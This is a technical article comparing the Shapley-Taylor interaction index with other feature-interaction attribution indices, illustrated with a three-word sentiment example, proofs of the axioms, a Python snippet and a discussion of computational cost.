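With twenty features, this loop makes about 200 million checks for the pairs alone. Running the fast transform in the opposite direction is quicker. This method first divides the dividend of each coalition T of size k or more by C(|T|, k). Then, for each feature in turn, it takes every coalition that lacks the feature and adds the current value of the same coalition with the feature included. After a pass for every feature, the entries for subsets of size k are the scores.

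### What the compression loses

Dhamdhere and colleagues apply the index to a majority vote, a model that outputs 1 if at least half of its features are present and 0 otherwise. At k = 2, each individual feature scores zero and each pair scores 1/C(n, 2). They conclude that majority functions consist entirely of interaction, which seems reasonable.

In a vote with five features where three are enough to win, each single feature scores 0 and each of the ten pairs scores 0.1. An AND of the same five features, which outputs 1 only when all five are present, gives the same scores. In both models, two features achieve nothing by themselves. The scores can't distinguish the models, even though the models disagree on fifteen of the 32 coalitions, all those with three or four members.

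Raising k to 3 still doesn't distinguish these two models, because each of the ten triples scores 0.1 in both. The scores differ at k = 4, where each triple scores 1 in the vote and 0 in the AND. But the explanation then contains 30 scores, hardly fewer than the 32 outputs in the model's full table.

### The five axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the Shapley-Taylor index is the only rule with five properties. Four of them are the group versions of linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. The fifth, the interaction distribution axiom, is new. It requires that in a game that has a nonzero value only when all of T is present, every proper subset of T with fewer than k members scores zero.

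The score of a subset with fewer than k features therefore measures only the effect that needs exactly those features. Subsets of size k also receive the effects of larger groups, because efficiency requires the scores to include those effects.

The other four axioms do not determine how to divide the full phrase's −3 between single words and pairs. At k = 2, symmetry gives each word the same share a and each pair the same share b, and efficiency requires 3a + 3b = −3. The Shapley-Taylor solution is a = 0 and b = −1, but a = −1 and b = 0, which gives everything to the single words, also satisfies the equation.

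Dhamdhere and colleagues mention a less artificial alternative, which applies the Shapley value twice by treating a feature's Shapley value as a game of its own and dividing it again. *Distributing Synergy Functions* gives the shares for this rule, which come to a = −⅓ and b = −⅔ here. The rule also moves part of every two-word dividend to the single words, even though the pair has its own score that could hold it.

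The interaction distribution axiom excludes all these alternatives by setting a to zero. The axiom is more a decision about what the scores should mean than a requirement of fairness, and critics object that it assigns too much to the subsets of size k.

### Why the axioms leave only one rule

The proof again uses the unanimity games u_T. By linearity, a rule's scores for these games determine its scores for every game, so it remains to show that the axioms determine the scores for each u_T.

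1. Suppose S has a member outside T. That member contributes zero to every coalition in u_T, so the dummy axiom gives S a score of zero.
2. Suppose S lies strictly inside T and has fewer than k members. The interaction distribution axiom gives it zero.
3. Suppose T has k members or fewer. The only subset left is T itself. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to 1, so T scores 1.
4. Suppose T has more than k members. The subsets left are those inside T with exactly k members. Symmetry gives them equal scores and efficiency makes the total 1, so each scores 1/C(|T|, k).

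These are the same shares that the random orders produced. It remains to show that the Shapley-Taylor index has all five properties. Linearity and symmetry hold because the index averages a linear quantity over every possible order. The dummy axiom holds because the joint effect of a group with a dummy feature is the difference between two equal quantities. Efficiency holds because in any order exactly one scored subset gets the 1 from u_T, either T itself or the last k members of T in that order. The interaction distribution axiom holds because the score of each subset smaller than k is its own dividend, and u_T has no dividend except at T.

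### The connection to Taylor series

A Taylor series describes a function by its derivatives at a single point. If the series stops early, a remainder term equals the exact difference between the function and the truncated series. The Shapley-Taylor index has the same structure, but a table of outputs for coalitions has no derivatives in the ordinary sense, so the table must first be converted into a smooth function.

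Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, supplied the method as a help in computing the values of large games. Let xᵢ be any number from 0 to 1, and define

f(x) = Σ over S ⊆ *N* of v(S) × Π over i ∈ S of xᵢ × Π over i ∉ S of (1 − xᵢ)

If each feature i stays in the input with probability xᵢ, independently of the others, then f(x) is the average output. When every xᵢ is 0 or 1, only one coalition is possible and f equals v. Multiplying out the products gives the polynomial whose coefficients are the dividends, which now also accepts fractions. For the three words, it is

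f = −x_N + 4x_G + 2x_A x_G − 6x_N x_G − 3x_A x_N x_G

Now give all the features the same probability t, and write g(t) for the result:

g(t) = 3t − 4t² − 3t³

As t rises from 0 to 1, the input goes from fully masked to complete, and g goes from 0 to −4. The coefficients are the sums of the dividends of each size. Expanding g at t = 0 and stopping after one term gives

g(1) = g(0) + g′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) g″(t) dt = 0 + 3 − 7

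The 3 is the total of the single-word scores at k = 2 and the −7 is the total of the pair scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that this match also holds for each subset separately. Subsets smaller than k score the mixed derivative of f at the fully masked input. Subsets of size k score

I_S = ∫₀¹ k(1 − t)^(k − 1) × ∂_S f(t, …, t) dt

where ∂_S means the derivative with respect to every feature in S. For "absolutely" and "good", the mixed derivative is 2 − 3t, and the integral of 2(1 − t)(2 − 3t) is 1, as before.

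The weight in the integral comes from the random orders. Let each feature arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. The arrival time t of the first member of S has probability density k(1 − t)^(k − 1). At that moment, each feature outside S is already present with probability t, so the expected joint effect of S is ∂_S f(t, …, t). Averaging over t gives the integral. For pairs, leaving out the weight 2(1 − t) gives the older Shapley interaction index, whose formula appears in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026).

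The remainder in the Shapley-Taylor expansion can be large, so the name "Taylor" can mislead. People usually cut off a Taylor series because the remainder is small near the point of expansion. Here the expansion starts from the fully masked input, and the input being explained is at the other end of the path. In the example, the remainder is more than twice the size of the term before it. The scores still add up to the exact total because the index includes the remainder in the scores for groups of size k.

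### The three applications of 2020

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, but they also tried the index on three models. All three experiments looked for pairs.

The sentiment model was a convolutional network trained on movie reviews. The researchers masked a word by setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zero. They ran the index on a hundred test reviews and published five of the interactions they found interesting, each as a fraction of the total change in the model's output. Three were positive: 0.778 for "won't be disappointed", 0.48 for "A crisp", and 0.1 for "both inspiring and pure joy", where "both" strengthened "inspiring". The other two were negative. In praise for "three excellent principal singers" and a "youthful and good-looking diva", the interaction was −0.224, opposite in direction to the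 words' separate effects. In a sentence about an actor and director who "make a terrific effort", it was −0.545.

They explain the −0.545 by suggesting that the network discounts sentiment in the third person, since reviewers write in the first person. This could be right, but one sentence isn't enough to establish it. They could easily have tested it by rewriting the sentence in the first person and measuring again. Five chosen examples also don't show how often large interactions have a sensible explanation. Because each pair score at k = 2 includes shares of the dividends of larger groups, part of the 0.48 for "A crisp" may come from a longer phrase, just as the −1 for "absolutely not" does.

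The house-price model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It was trained on 385 of the 506 entries in the Boston housing data, which has 13 features, and tested on the other 121. A masked feature took its average value in the training data. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. When the predicted price was below average, the single scores were negative but the pair scores were positive, so two bad signs together lowered the predicted price by less than the sum of their separate effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues think correlation between the features is the cause. A simpler possible cause is that a random forest can't predict a price below the lowest one in its training data, so the effects of several bad signs must eventually level off.

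scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* page now strongly discourages using this dataset except to teach or study ethical problems in data science. One of its variables assumes that racial self-segregation raised house prices. The software library has deprecated the function that loads the data, and its maintainers suggest housing data from California or from Ames, Iowa, instead.

With 13 features there are only 8,192 coalitions, so the exact calculation was feasible. For tables with more features, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact method for forests that avoids listing coalitions. Each leaf of a tree is active when certain features are present and certain others are absent, and a simple formula gives the dividends of such a rule. The algorithm adds up the contributions leaf by leaf, and the time it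 takes per score is proportional to the size of the trees. It works for any index whose scores are weighted sums of dividends, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the subsets, including Shapley-Taylor.

The third model was QANet, which answers a question by picking out a span of text from a paragraph. Dhamdhere and colleagues used SQuAD, a standard set of such questions. Earlier work had measured which question words the model relied on, but had not found the words they matched in the paragraph. The pair scores identified these matches. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, "total touchdowns" matched the same phrase in the paragraph. An interaction index suits this task because a match depends on two words together. The evidence is again two examples rather than a success rate.

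### What preselection can miss

Sentences and paragraphs have too many words for the exact formula. For both text models, the researchers first selected a small set of influential words and calculated interactions only among those. Picking ten words out of thirty, for example, would reduce the number of coalitions from about a billion to 1,024.

They made the selection with Integrated Gradients, a method that scores single features. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to its actual value x and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature on the way:

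IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where F is the model as a function of its numerical inputs. The problem is that a feature's effects can cancel along the path. If F is the polynomial f for the three words, the score of "absolutely" is the integral of 2t − 3t², which is 1 − 1 = 0. The preselection would drop the word, and with it both the +2 that it adds to "good" and the −3 of the full phrase. A real network needn't behave like this polynomial between the baseline and the input, so its cancellations may occur elsewhere. But a method that scores single features can always overlook one that matters only through interactions with opposite signs, and such features are a main reason for using an interaction index.

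The scores of the remaining words also depend on whether the dropped words are masked or left in the input, which Dhamdhere and colleagues don't specify. If "absolutely" is always masked, the pair "not good" scores −6 and the total is −3, the output for "not good". If "absolutely" is always left in, the pair scores −9 and the total is −4. The full calculation gave the pair −7. A partial safeguard is to keep any word that noticeably changes the output when added to the empty input or removed from the full one. This test would keep "absolutely", since removing it changes the output from −4 to −3.

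### A shortcut with the same name

Later work has often used the index's name for something simpler. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, studied pairs of features in the language models GPT-2 and BERT, a speech model and image classifiers. For each pair, they compared the output for the full input with the outputs after masking one feature, the other, and both. They divided the size of the resulting joint effect by the size of the full output. In the notation used here, for a single output, this is

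|δᵢⱼ v(*N* ∖ {i, j})| / |v(*N*)|

It needs only four outputs per pair, which made it possible to analyze many sentences. In BERT, word pairs inside an idiom interacted more strongly than the average pair. Among pairs the same distance apart in the text, those with a closer grammatical relationship also tended to interact more.

However, the measure uses only the joint effect with every other feature present, which is one of those that the Shapley-Taylor index averages. The researchers cut their sentences to 50 tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes. With 50 features and k = 2, that joint effect has a weight of 1/1,225 in the index. For "absolutely" and "good", the measure would be 1/4, based on the −1 that occurs when "not" is present. It would miss the +2 that occurs without "not" and lose the minus sign of the −1. The findings about idioms and grammar are still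 evidence about how words interact in a nearly complete sentence, but Shapley-Taylor scores for the same sentences could rank the pairs differently.

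## Choosing between Shapley-Taylor and other interaction indices

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) point out in *SHAP-IQ* that any interaction index satisfying linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom scores a subset S by a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the size of S and the size of the coalition it joins. Efficiency does not uniquely determine these weights when groups are scored, so each index adds its own requirement. Fumagalli and colleagues call the definition of a unique Shapley interaction index an open research question.

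The choice matters only if the model has sizeable dividends for groups larger than k. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove this for Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and their own n-Shapley values. If the model is a sum of terms with at most k features each, all three indices give every subset its own dividend. The proof assumes that the analyst fills in masked features without regard to the values of the others, or that the features are statistically independent. For "absolutely not good" at k = 2, the three indices differ only in how they divide the full phrase's dividend of −3.

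### The Shapley interaction index

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced this index in 1999, extending a score for pairs that Owen had proposed in 1972. To score a group S, fuse its members into one artificial player and put that player and the other features in a random order. Then compute the discrete derivative of S at the coalition T of features that come first, and average over all orders:

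I_S = Σ over T ⊆ *N* ∖ S of [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × δ_S v(T)

For "absolutely" and "good", the only two players to order are the fused pair and "not". The joint effect is 2 if the pair comes first and −1 if "not" comes first, so the score is their average, 0.5. Shapley-Taylor instead weights these two effects by ⅔ and ⅓, respectively.

The index must also satisfy the recursive axiom, which requires a pair's score to equal one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. With "good" always present, "absolutely" contributes 2 when added before "not" and −1 when added after it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Without "good", it contributes nothing in either order, so the pair's score is 0.5, as before.

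In terms of dividends, the formula is shorter:

I_S = Σ over T ⊇ S of m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

This index measures the average joint effect of each group, which does not depend on the analyst's choice of k. Its scores do not divide up the output, because the single-feature scores are the Shapley values, which already add up to −4 in the example, and the pair scores add another −8.5.

### n-Shapley values

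Bordt and von Luxburg restore efficiency by correcting the smaller groups. (The n in the name is their symbol for the order of explanation, which is k in the formulas below.) Write J_S for the Shapley interaction index of S. The scores of order k are

I_S(k) = J_S, if |S| = k

I_S(k) = I_S(k − 1) + B_(k − |S|) × Σ over K ⊆ *N* ∖ S with |K| = k − |S| of J_(S ∪ K), if |S| < k

where the B's are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that starts with B₁ = −½, B₂ = ⅙ and B₃ = 0. At k = 2 the rule is simple. Each feature starts with its Shapley value and gives up half of the score of every pair it belongs to. A pair has two members, so the singles lose exactly as much in total as the pairs add, and the overall total stays at v(*N*) − v(∅). "Good" gets 1 − ½(0.5 − 7.5) = 4.5.

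At k = 1 these scores are the Shapley values, and at k = n they are the dividends. Shapley-Taylor gives the same scores at both of these values of k, but different scores in between.

### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. Grabisch and Roubens extended it to groups by giving the same weight to every coalition that S could join:

I_S = (1/2^(n − |S|)) × Σ over T ⊆ *N* ∖ S of δ_S v(T) = Σ over T ⊇ S of m(T) / 2^(|T| − |S|)

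This is the Fourier coefficient of S multiplied by (−2)^|S|, so "good" scores 1.25. The index fails efficiency even for single features, meaning that their scores do not generally add up to the value of the full coalition. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) attributes this failure to the fixed weights.

In exchange, the Banzhaf index gives consistent scores when features merge. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, point out that one text parser may treat "isn't" as a single unit while another splits it into "is" and "n't". The index's scores for the two pieces add up to its score for the whole. This property, called generalized 2-efficiency, also covers interactions, so the scores of "is" and "n't" with a third word add up to the score of "isn't" with that word.

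The three-word example shows the difference. If a parser joins "not" and "good" into one feature, that feature has a Banzhaf value of −3.5, which is the sum of the two words' separate Banzhaf values, −4.75 and 1.25. Its Shapley value is also −3.5, but the two words' separate Shapley values add up to −4. The merged feature's interaction with "absolutely" is −1. The Banzhaf scores for pairing "absolutely" with each of the two words separately also add up to −1, whereas the Shapley-Taylor scores for the same pairs at k = 2 add up to 0.

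Patel and colleagues also tested the Shapley interaction index on a random forest trained on census data, in which two columns recorded the same education level, once as a category and once as a number. For one person, the interactions of these columns with marital status were −0.068 and 0.05. Merging the columns should have given the sum of the two, −0.018, but gave −0.077. This discrepancy is a problem when comparing explanations across tokenizers or versions of a table, but it matters much less for one model with fixed features.

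### Faith-Shap, an index defined by regression

The Shapley value has another definition that involves no orders of arrival. Suppose someone tries to predict the output of every coalition by adding up the scores of its members. With suitable weights on the coalitions, the scores with the smallest squared error are the Shapley values. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar extend this definition to groups. Their scores minimize

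Σ over S ⊆ *N* of μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ over T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ k of I_T ]²

where the weight of a coalition is

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

and the empty and full coalitions have infinite weight. An infinite weight means that the scores must reproduce that output exactly, which is what efficiency requires. The authors prove that these are the only weights for which the regression satisfies all four Shapley axioms. So the extra demand here is that the scores must be the best fit under some weighting of the coalitions.

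The solution is the dividend plus a correction for larger groups:

I_S = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × |S|/(k + |S|) × C(k, |S|) × Σ over T ⊃ S with |T| > k of [ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] × m(T)

At k = 2, a three-feature dividend adds ½ of its value to each pair of its features and subtracts ⅙ of its value from each single feature. The full phrase's dividend of −3 therefore adds −1.5 to each pair and +0.5 to each word.

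Giving all coalitions equal, finite weight produces a different index, Faith-Banzhaf. Its scores for groups of size k are the Banzhaf interaction scores. It doesn't satisfy efficiency, because the regression no longer has to match the model's output on the full input. Thies and colleagues estimated Faith-Banzhaf scores of order 2 for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

### The indices side by side

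Here are the scores for "absolutely not good" at k = 2:

| Subset | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction | n-Shapley | Banzhaf interaction | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| N | −1 | −5 | −0.5 | −4.75 | −0.5 |
| G | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| AN | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| AG | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| NG | −7 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Total | −4 | −12.5 | −4 | −11.75 | −4 |

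All of them satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They differ on the rest:

| Index | Efficiency | Recursive axiom | Merging (2-efficiency) | Interaction distribution | Best fit under some weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Shapley interaction | no | yes | no | no | no |
| n-Shapley | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | yes | yes | no | no |
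| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Four of the five columns have the same pair scores, partly because there are only three words. When every other feature is present with probability t, the joint effect of "absolutely" and "good" averages 2 − 3t, and the indices differ in how they weight t. The Shapley interaction index weights all values of t equally, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that it is the average of the Banzhaf scores computed at every t. The ordinary Banzhaf index uses only t = ½. Faith-Shap uses the weight 6t(1 − t), which is largest in the middle. These weightings all have a mean of ½, so they give the same score whenever the average joint effect is linear in t. The Shapley-Taylor weight 2(1 − t) has a mean of ⅓, so its score differs here.

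The agreement ends when four features interact. Each pair of those features gets 1/6 of the four-feature dividend under Shapley-Taylor, 1/4 under Banzhaf, 3/10 under Faith-Shap, and 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley.

Once the dividends are available, switching between indices takes one function that gives the share of a dividend of size t that goes to a subset of size s:

```python
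from math import comb

n, k = 3, 2
m = [0, 0, -1, 0, 4, 2, -6, -3]
size = [bin(S).count("1") for S in range(2**n)]

def shapley_interaction(s, t):
    return 1 / (t - s + 1)

def banzhaf(s, t):
    return 1 / 2**(t - s)

def faith_shap(s, t):
    if t <= k:
        return float(s == t)
    return ((-1)**(k - s) * s / (k + s) * comb(k, s)
            * comb(t - 1, k) / comb(t + k - 1, k + s))

def scores(share):
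    return {S: sum(share(size[S], size[T]) * m[T]
                   for T in range(2**n) if T & S == S)
            for S in range(1, 2**n) if size[S] <= k}

print(scores(faith_shap))
# {1: 0.5, 2: -0.5, 3: -1.5, 4: 4.5, 5: 0.5, 6: -7.5}
```

### How well the scores predict other coalitions

The sum of the scores inside a coalition is a prediction of the model's output for that coalition. For "absolutely good", Shapley-Taylor predicts 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 and Faith-Shap predicts 0.5 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.5, while the model outputs 6. Shapley-Taylor is exact for the empty input, the single words and the full phrase, but it is off by 1 for each two-word coalition. Faith-Shap is off by 0.5 for every coalition except the empty and full ones. The squared errors add up to 3 for Shapley-Taylor, 1.5 for Faith-Shap and 1.125 for Faith-Banzhaf. Faith-Banzhaf has the lowest total, but it is off by 0.375 for every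 coalition, including the full phrase that the user wanted to explain.

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls Faith-Shap the principled choice when fidelity matters. That is true if fidelity means squared error under Faith-Shap's own weights, which are very uneven. With twenty features, a coalition of one feature weighs 48,620 times as much as a coalition of ten. The axioms fix these weights regardless of which coalitions the user cares about. Equal weights instead favor mid-sized coalitions, because about 74% of all coalitions contain between eight and twelve of the twenty features.

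### The case for Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue from a model with three features and one three-way interaction, which they call a cross:

v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃

Each feature adds 1 by itself, and the three together add a further c. One would expect each feature to score 1 and the three pairs to share c equally. Shapley-Taylor gives these scores, with c/3 for each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the pair scores add up to 3c/2 instead of c.

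To get comparable single scores for the rival index, they subtract half of each pair score from the Shapley values, which is the n-Shapley rule at k = 2. They mistakenly report the result as 1 − c/3. The Shapley value is 1 + c/3 and the correction is ½(c/2 + c/2), so their formula gives 1 − c/6. The objection still holds, but the single scores turn negative when c is above 6, not above 3.

Faith-Shap, which came later, gives the same scores of c/2 for each pair and 1 − c/6 for each feature. When c = 12, each feature scores −1, although adding any feature to any coalition raises the output by at least 1. Each pair scores 6, which offsets the negative scores. A reader who treats the single-feature scores as the features' effects would wrongly conclude that every feature lowers the output.

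The inflation grows with the size of the interaction. For an AND of n features, the pair scores add up to 1 under Shapley-Taylor and to n/2 under the Shapley interaction index, which is 10 for twenty features. Under Faith-Shap, they add up to 3(n − 1)/(n + 1), which stays below 3, and negative single-feature scores bring the total back to 1.

Their other example is the majority vote. Shapley-Taylor at k = 2 assigns the whole output to the pairs, while the Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero. When the output depends only on how many features are present, a pair's Shapley interaction index simplifies to the contribution of the last feature to arrive minus that of the first, all divided by n − 1. In a vote among three or more, neither the first nor the last voter changes the result, so the score is zero.

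This example is less convincing than the cross. Any two of the three voters have a joint effect of +1 when the third is absent and −1 when the third is present, so zero is a fair average, though it hides the two opposite effects. Faith-Shap also gives the pairs zero and gives each voter ⅓, which is a sensible summary of a vote in which everyone counts equally. Dhamdhere and colleagues also find it unintuitive that the Shapley interaction index scores the three voters together at −2, but that is the dividend of the full set, and Shapley-Taylor gives the same number at k = 3.

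### The case against it

The *Faith-Shap* paper replies with a game for eleven people who work on a task. The task needs at least two people. Each person then contributes 1, and each pair loses p on average because its members may fail to cooperate:

v(S) = 0, if |S| ≤ 1

v(S) = |S| − p × C(|S|, 2), otherwise

The natural description is a score of about 1 for each person and about −p for each pair. At k = 2 the indices give the following scores:

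| Index | Single, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Single, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| n-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |

Shapley-Taylor gets the sign of the pairs wrong at p = 0.1 and gives only zero scores at p = 0.2, because its scores depend on very few of the outputs. A single score at k = 2 is v({i}) − v(∅), which is zero because one person can't do the task alone. Efficiency then assigns the whole of v(*N*) to the pairs, and symmetry makes their scores equal. At p = 0.1, the full team earns 11 − 5.5 = 5.5, so each of the 55 pairs gets 0.1. At p = 0.2, the full team's losses cancel its contributions, so every pair gets zero. Teams of five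 or six people earn 3 at p = 0.2, but their earnings don't affect any score.

Faith-Shap predicts about 2.9 for a team of five at p = 0.2, close to the true 3. Its only large error is for a lone worker, where it predicts 0.95 instead of 0.

The same point holds in a second game, which has rising returns. Eleven members of a family can each run a wind turbine that brings in 3 units. The first turbine costs nothing because the family already owns it, and the more new ones the family builds, the less each costs. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 3 and each pair −0.29, even though larger projects are more efficient. Faith-Shap gives each person 1.20 and each pair 0.07.

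Patel and colleagues have a related complaint about the term c·x₁x₂x₃ on its own. At k = 3, Shapley-Taylor gives the pair {1, 2} a score of 0 however large c becomes, even though the pair's joint effect grows with c whenever the third feature is present. They want a score that grows too. (They give the pair's Banzhaf score as c, but their formula yields c/2.)

### What the low-order scores are for

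Defenders of Shapley-Taylor can answer that these zeros are correct, since a person working alone earns nothing and two features of a three-way cross do nothing without the third. The interaction distribution axiom keeps the effects of larger groups out of the scores for groups smaller than k, and no other index in the table guarantees that at k = 2. Faith-Shap's 0.5 for "absolutely" is false as a statement about the word by itself, because the word changes nothing when it is the only one present. The 0.5 offsets pair scores that are too low.

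In the wind turbine example, the first member earns 3, but two members together earn only about 1.8 because they lose the free turbine. The interaction is therefore negative near the empty coalition.

This answer covers only the scores below size k. The pairs in the eleven-person game are at size k, where Shapley-Taylor mixes in every larger dividend, and their score of 0.1 is neither an exact effect nor a good summary. Raising k to 3 makes the pair scores exact, but they change from 0.1 to 1.9, which is what two people earn together. Each of the 165 triples then gets −0.6. Raising k further doesn't stabilize the scores, because the dividends from size three upward are −3, 4, −5 and so on, up to −11 for the full team. The game is easy to describe in words but hard to describe as a sum of ANDs, and an index built on exact dividends has the same difficulty.

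### A rule for choosing

Shapley-Taylor suits questions about what a feature or small group does when added to the baseline, with k set one higher than the size of the largest group of interest. For pairs, this means computing k = 3 and treating the triples as a remainder. The baseline should be a sensible starting point, such as an average customer, because the scores for groups smaller than k describe the model's behavior close to it. An entirely blank sentence may be a poor choice.

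If the scores must add up to the prediction, for example because a report has to account for the whole of a credit score, the options are Shapley-Taylor, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap. The Shapley interaction index and both Banzhaf indices don't guarantee that sum. Shapley-Taylor is the easiest of the three to explain, since each group up to the chosen maximum size keeps its own dividend, and the dividend of any larger group is split equally among its subsets of that maximum size.

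Faith-Shap is the better choice for studying how the model behaves across many masked inputs, and it usually takes less computation to estimate by sampling. Its scores should be read together as one formula, because a single score on its own can have the wrong sign, as in the cross with c = 12. Faith-Banzhaf is better if all coalitions matter equally and a small error on the full input is acceptable. The plain Banzhaf index suits comparisons between different ways of splitting the same input.

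When none of these questions clearly applies, it helps to compute both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at the same k. Any difference between them comes from the dividends of groups with more than k features, so a big gap is a reason to raise k before interpreting either set of scores. A small gap is weaker evidence, since the dividends of these larger groups can cancel when they have opposite signs. For the pair "absolutely not", Shapley-Taylor gives −1 and Faith-Shap gives −1.5 at k = 2, while at k = 3 both give the pair's true dividend of 0.

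## Why the number of subsets limits the method

Every index in the comparison is a weighted sum of dividends, so a full set of exact scores requires the model's output for all 2^n coalitions. For long inputs, this means too many calls to the model, too many scores to store, and too many for a person to read. Solving one of these problems often leaves the others. For example, a computer can calculate all 1,048,575 dividends of a twenty-feature input in reasonable time, but that is still too many for a person to read.

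### Calls to the model

The table assumes a model that handles 1,000 masked inputs a second, which is optimistic for a large language model.

| Features n | Coalitions 2^n | Time for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^19 years |

Each added feature doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more features. The fast Möbius transform doesn't remove this limit, because it needs the model's output for every subset first.

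In practice, calculating exact scores by evaluating every coalition is feasible only for small games. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, a Python package that computes Shapley-Taylor scores and many other indices. For their benchmark, they evaluated every coalition in games with up to 16 players, which takes up to 65,536 evaluations per game, and saved the outputs so other researchers don't have to repeat the work. For larger games, they used only models whose exact scores follow from a formula, such as tree ensembles.

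### Why no general shortcut exists

No algorithm can get exact dividends from fewer outputs without assuming something about the model. Any 2^n − 1 numbers, one for each nonempty coalition, are the dividends of some value function. That function gives each coalition the sum of the numbers for the coalition and its nonempty subsets. Knowing some of the dividends therefore doesn't constrain the rest.

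Suppose an analyst has measured the output of every coalition except A and guesses v(A). Whenever S contains A, v(A) appears in the closed form for the dividend m(S) with a coefficient of +1 or −1. Any error in the guess therefore produces an error of the same size, up to sign, in the dividends of all 2^(n − |A|) sets that contain A.

For instance, someone might skip "absolutely good" and assume it scores 4, like "good" alone, when the true output is 6. The dividend of "absolutely" and "good" then comes out as 0 instead of 2, and the three-word dividend as −1 instead of −3. The dividends still add up to −4, because their total depends only on the full phrase and the empty one, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

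The same argument applies to Shapley-Taylor scores of size k, although a single gap does much less damage. Any coalition A splits in exactly one way into members of S and other features, so v(A) occurs once in the formula for I_S and nothing cancels it. Its weight is

(k/n) / C(n − 1, |A ∖ S|)

with a plus or minus sign. For a pair among twenty features, this is a tenth if A contains no feature outside the pair, but only about one millionth if A contains nine of them. An exact pair score needs all the outputs, but most of them barely affect it, which is why estimating the score from a sample can work.

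A sample of coalitions can still miss something important. Suppose a model with 100 features outputs 0 for every coalition except one, where it outputs 1. An analyst who tries a million random coalitions has about one chance in 10^24 of finding the exception. Trained networks probably don't behave this way, and methods for hundreds of features rely on that by assuming that only a few terms are large. But the analyst can't confirm this assumption for certain without running the model on every coalition.

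So far we have assumed that the analyst can only feed inputs to the model and record the outputs. Looking inside the model can reduce the computation, as it does with decision trees. Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, show that the difficulty depends heavily on how the value function is stored. They prove that computing the Shapley-Taylor index exactly is #P-hard for general tensor networks, which represent a huge table as many small tables multiplied together. This makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

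The calculation becomes efficient if the small tables form a single chain, called a tensor train. The output for a coalition is then a product of n matrices, one per feature, with the choice of matrix depending on whether the feature is present or masked. The outputs of all coalitions can be summed by adding each feature's two matrices and multiplying the n results. With 100 features, this replaces 10^30 terms with 100 small additions and a chain of multiplications. Hasegawa and Okada prove that the weights in the Shapley-Taylor formula also have this form when k is fixed, so the same method works for the index.

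The difficulty comes from how the model is represented rather than from the index. This helps little with an ordinary neural network, which doesn't come as a tensor train. Any table of outputs can be written as a tensor train, but with n features the matrices in the middle of the chain may need up to 2^(n/2) rows. For 100 features, that is about 10^15 rows.

### What a limit on group size saves

Scoring only groups of up to k features leaves roughly n^k/k! scores when n is much larger than k. The number is far below 2^n, but it still grows quickly:

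| Group size | 20 features | 100 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 4,950 | 124,750 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 161,700 | 20,708,500 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 3,921,225 | about 2.6 billion |
| 5 | 15,504 | 75,287,520 | about 255 billion |

Storage is the easiest of the three problems. At eight bytes per number, the scores for all groups of up to five features, out of 100, take about 635 megabytes, which a laptop can easily store. But the full list of dividends for 40 features would take about 8.8 terabytes.

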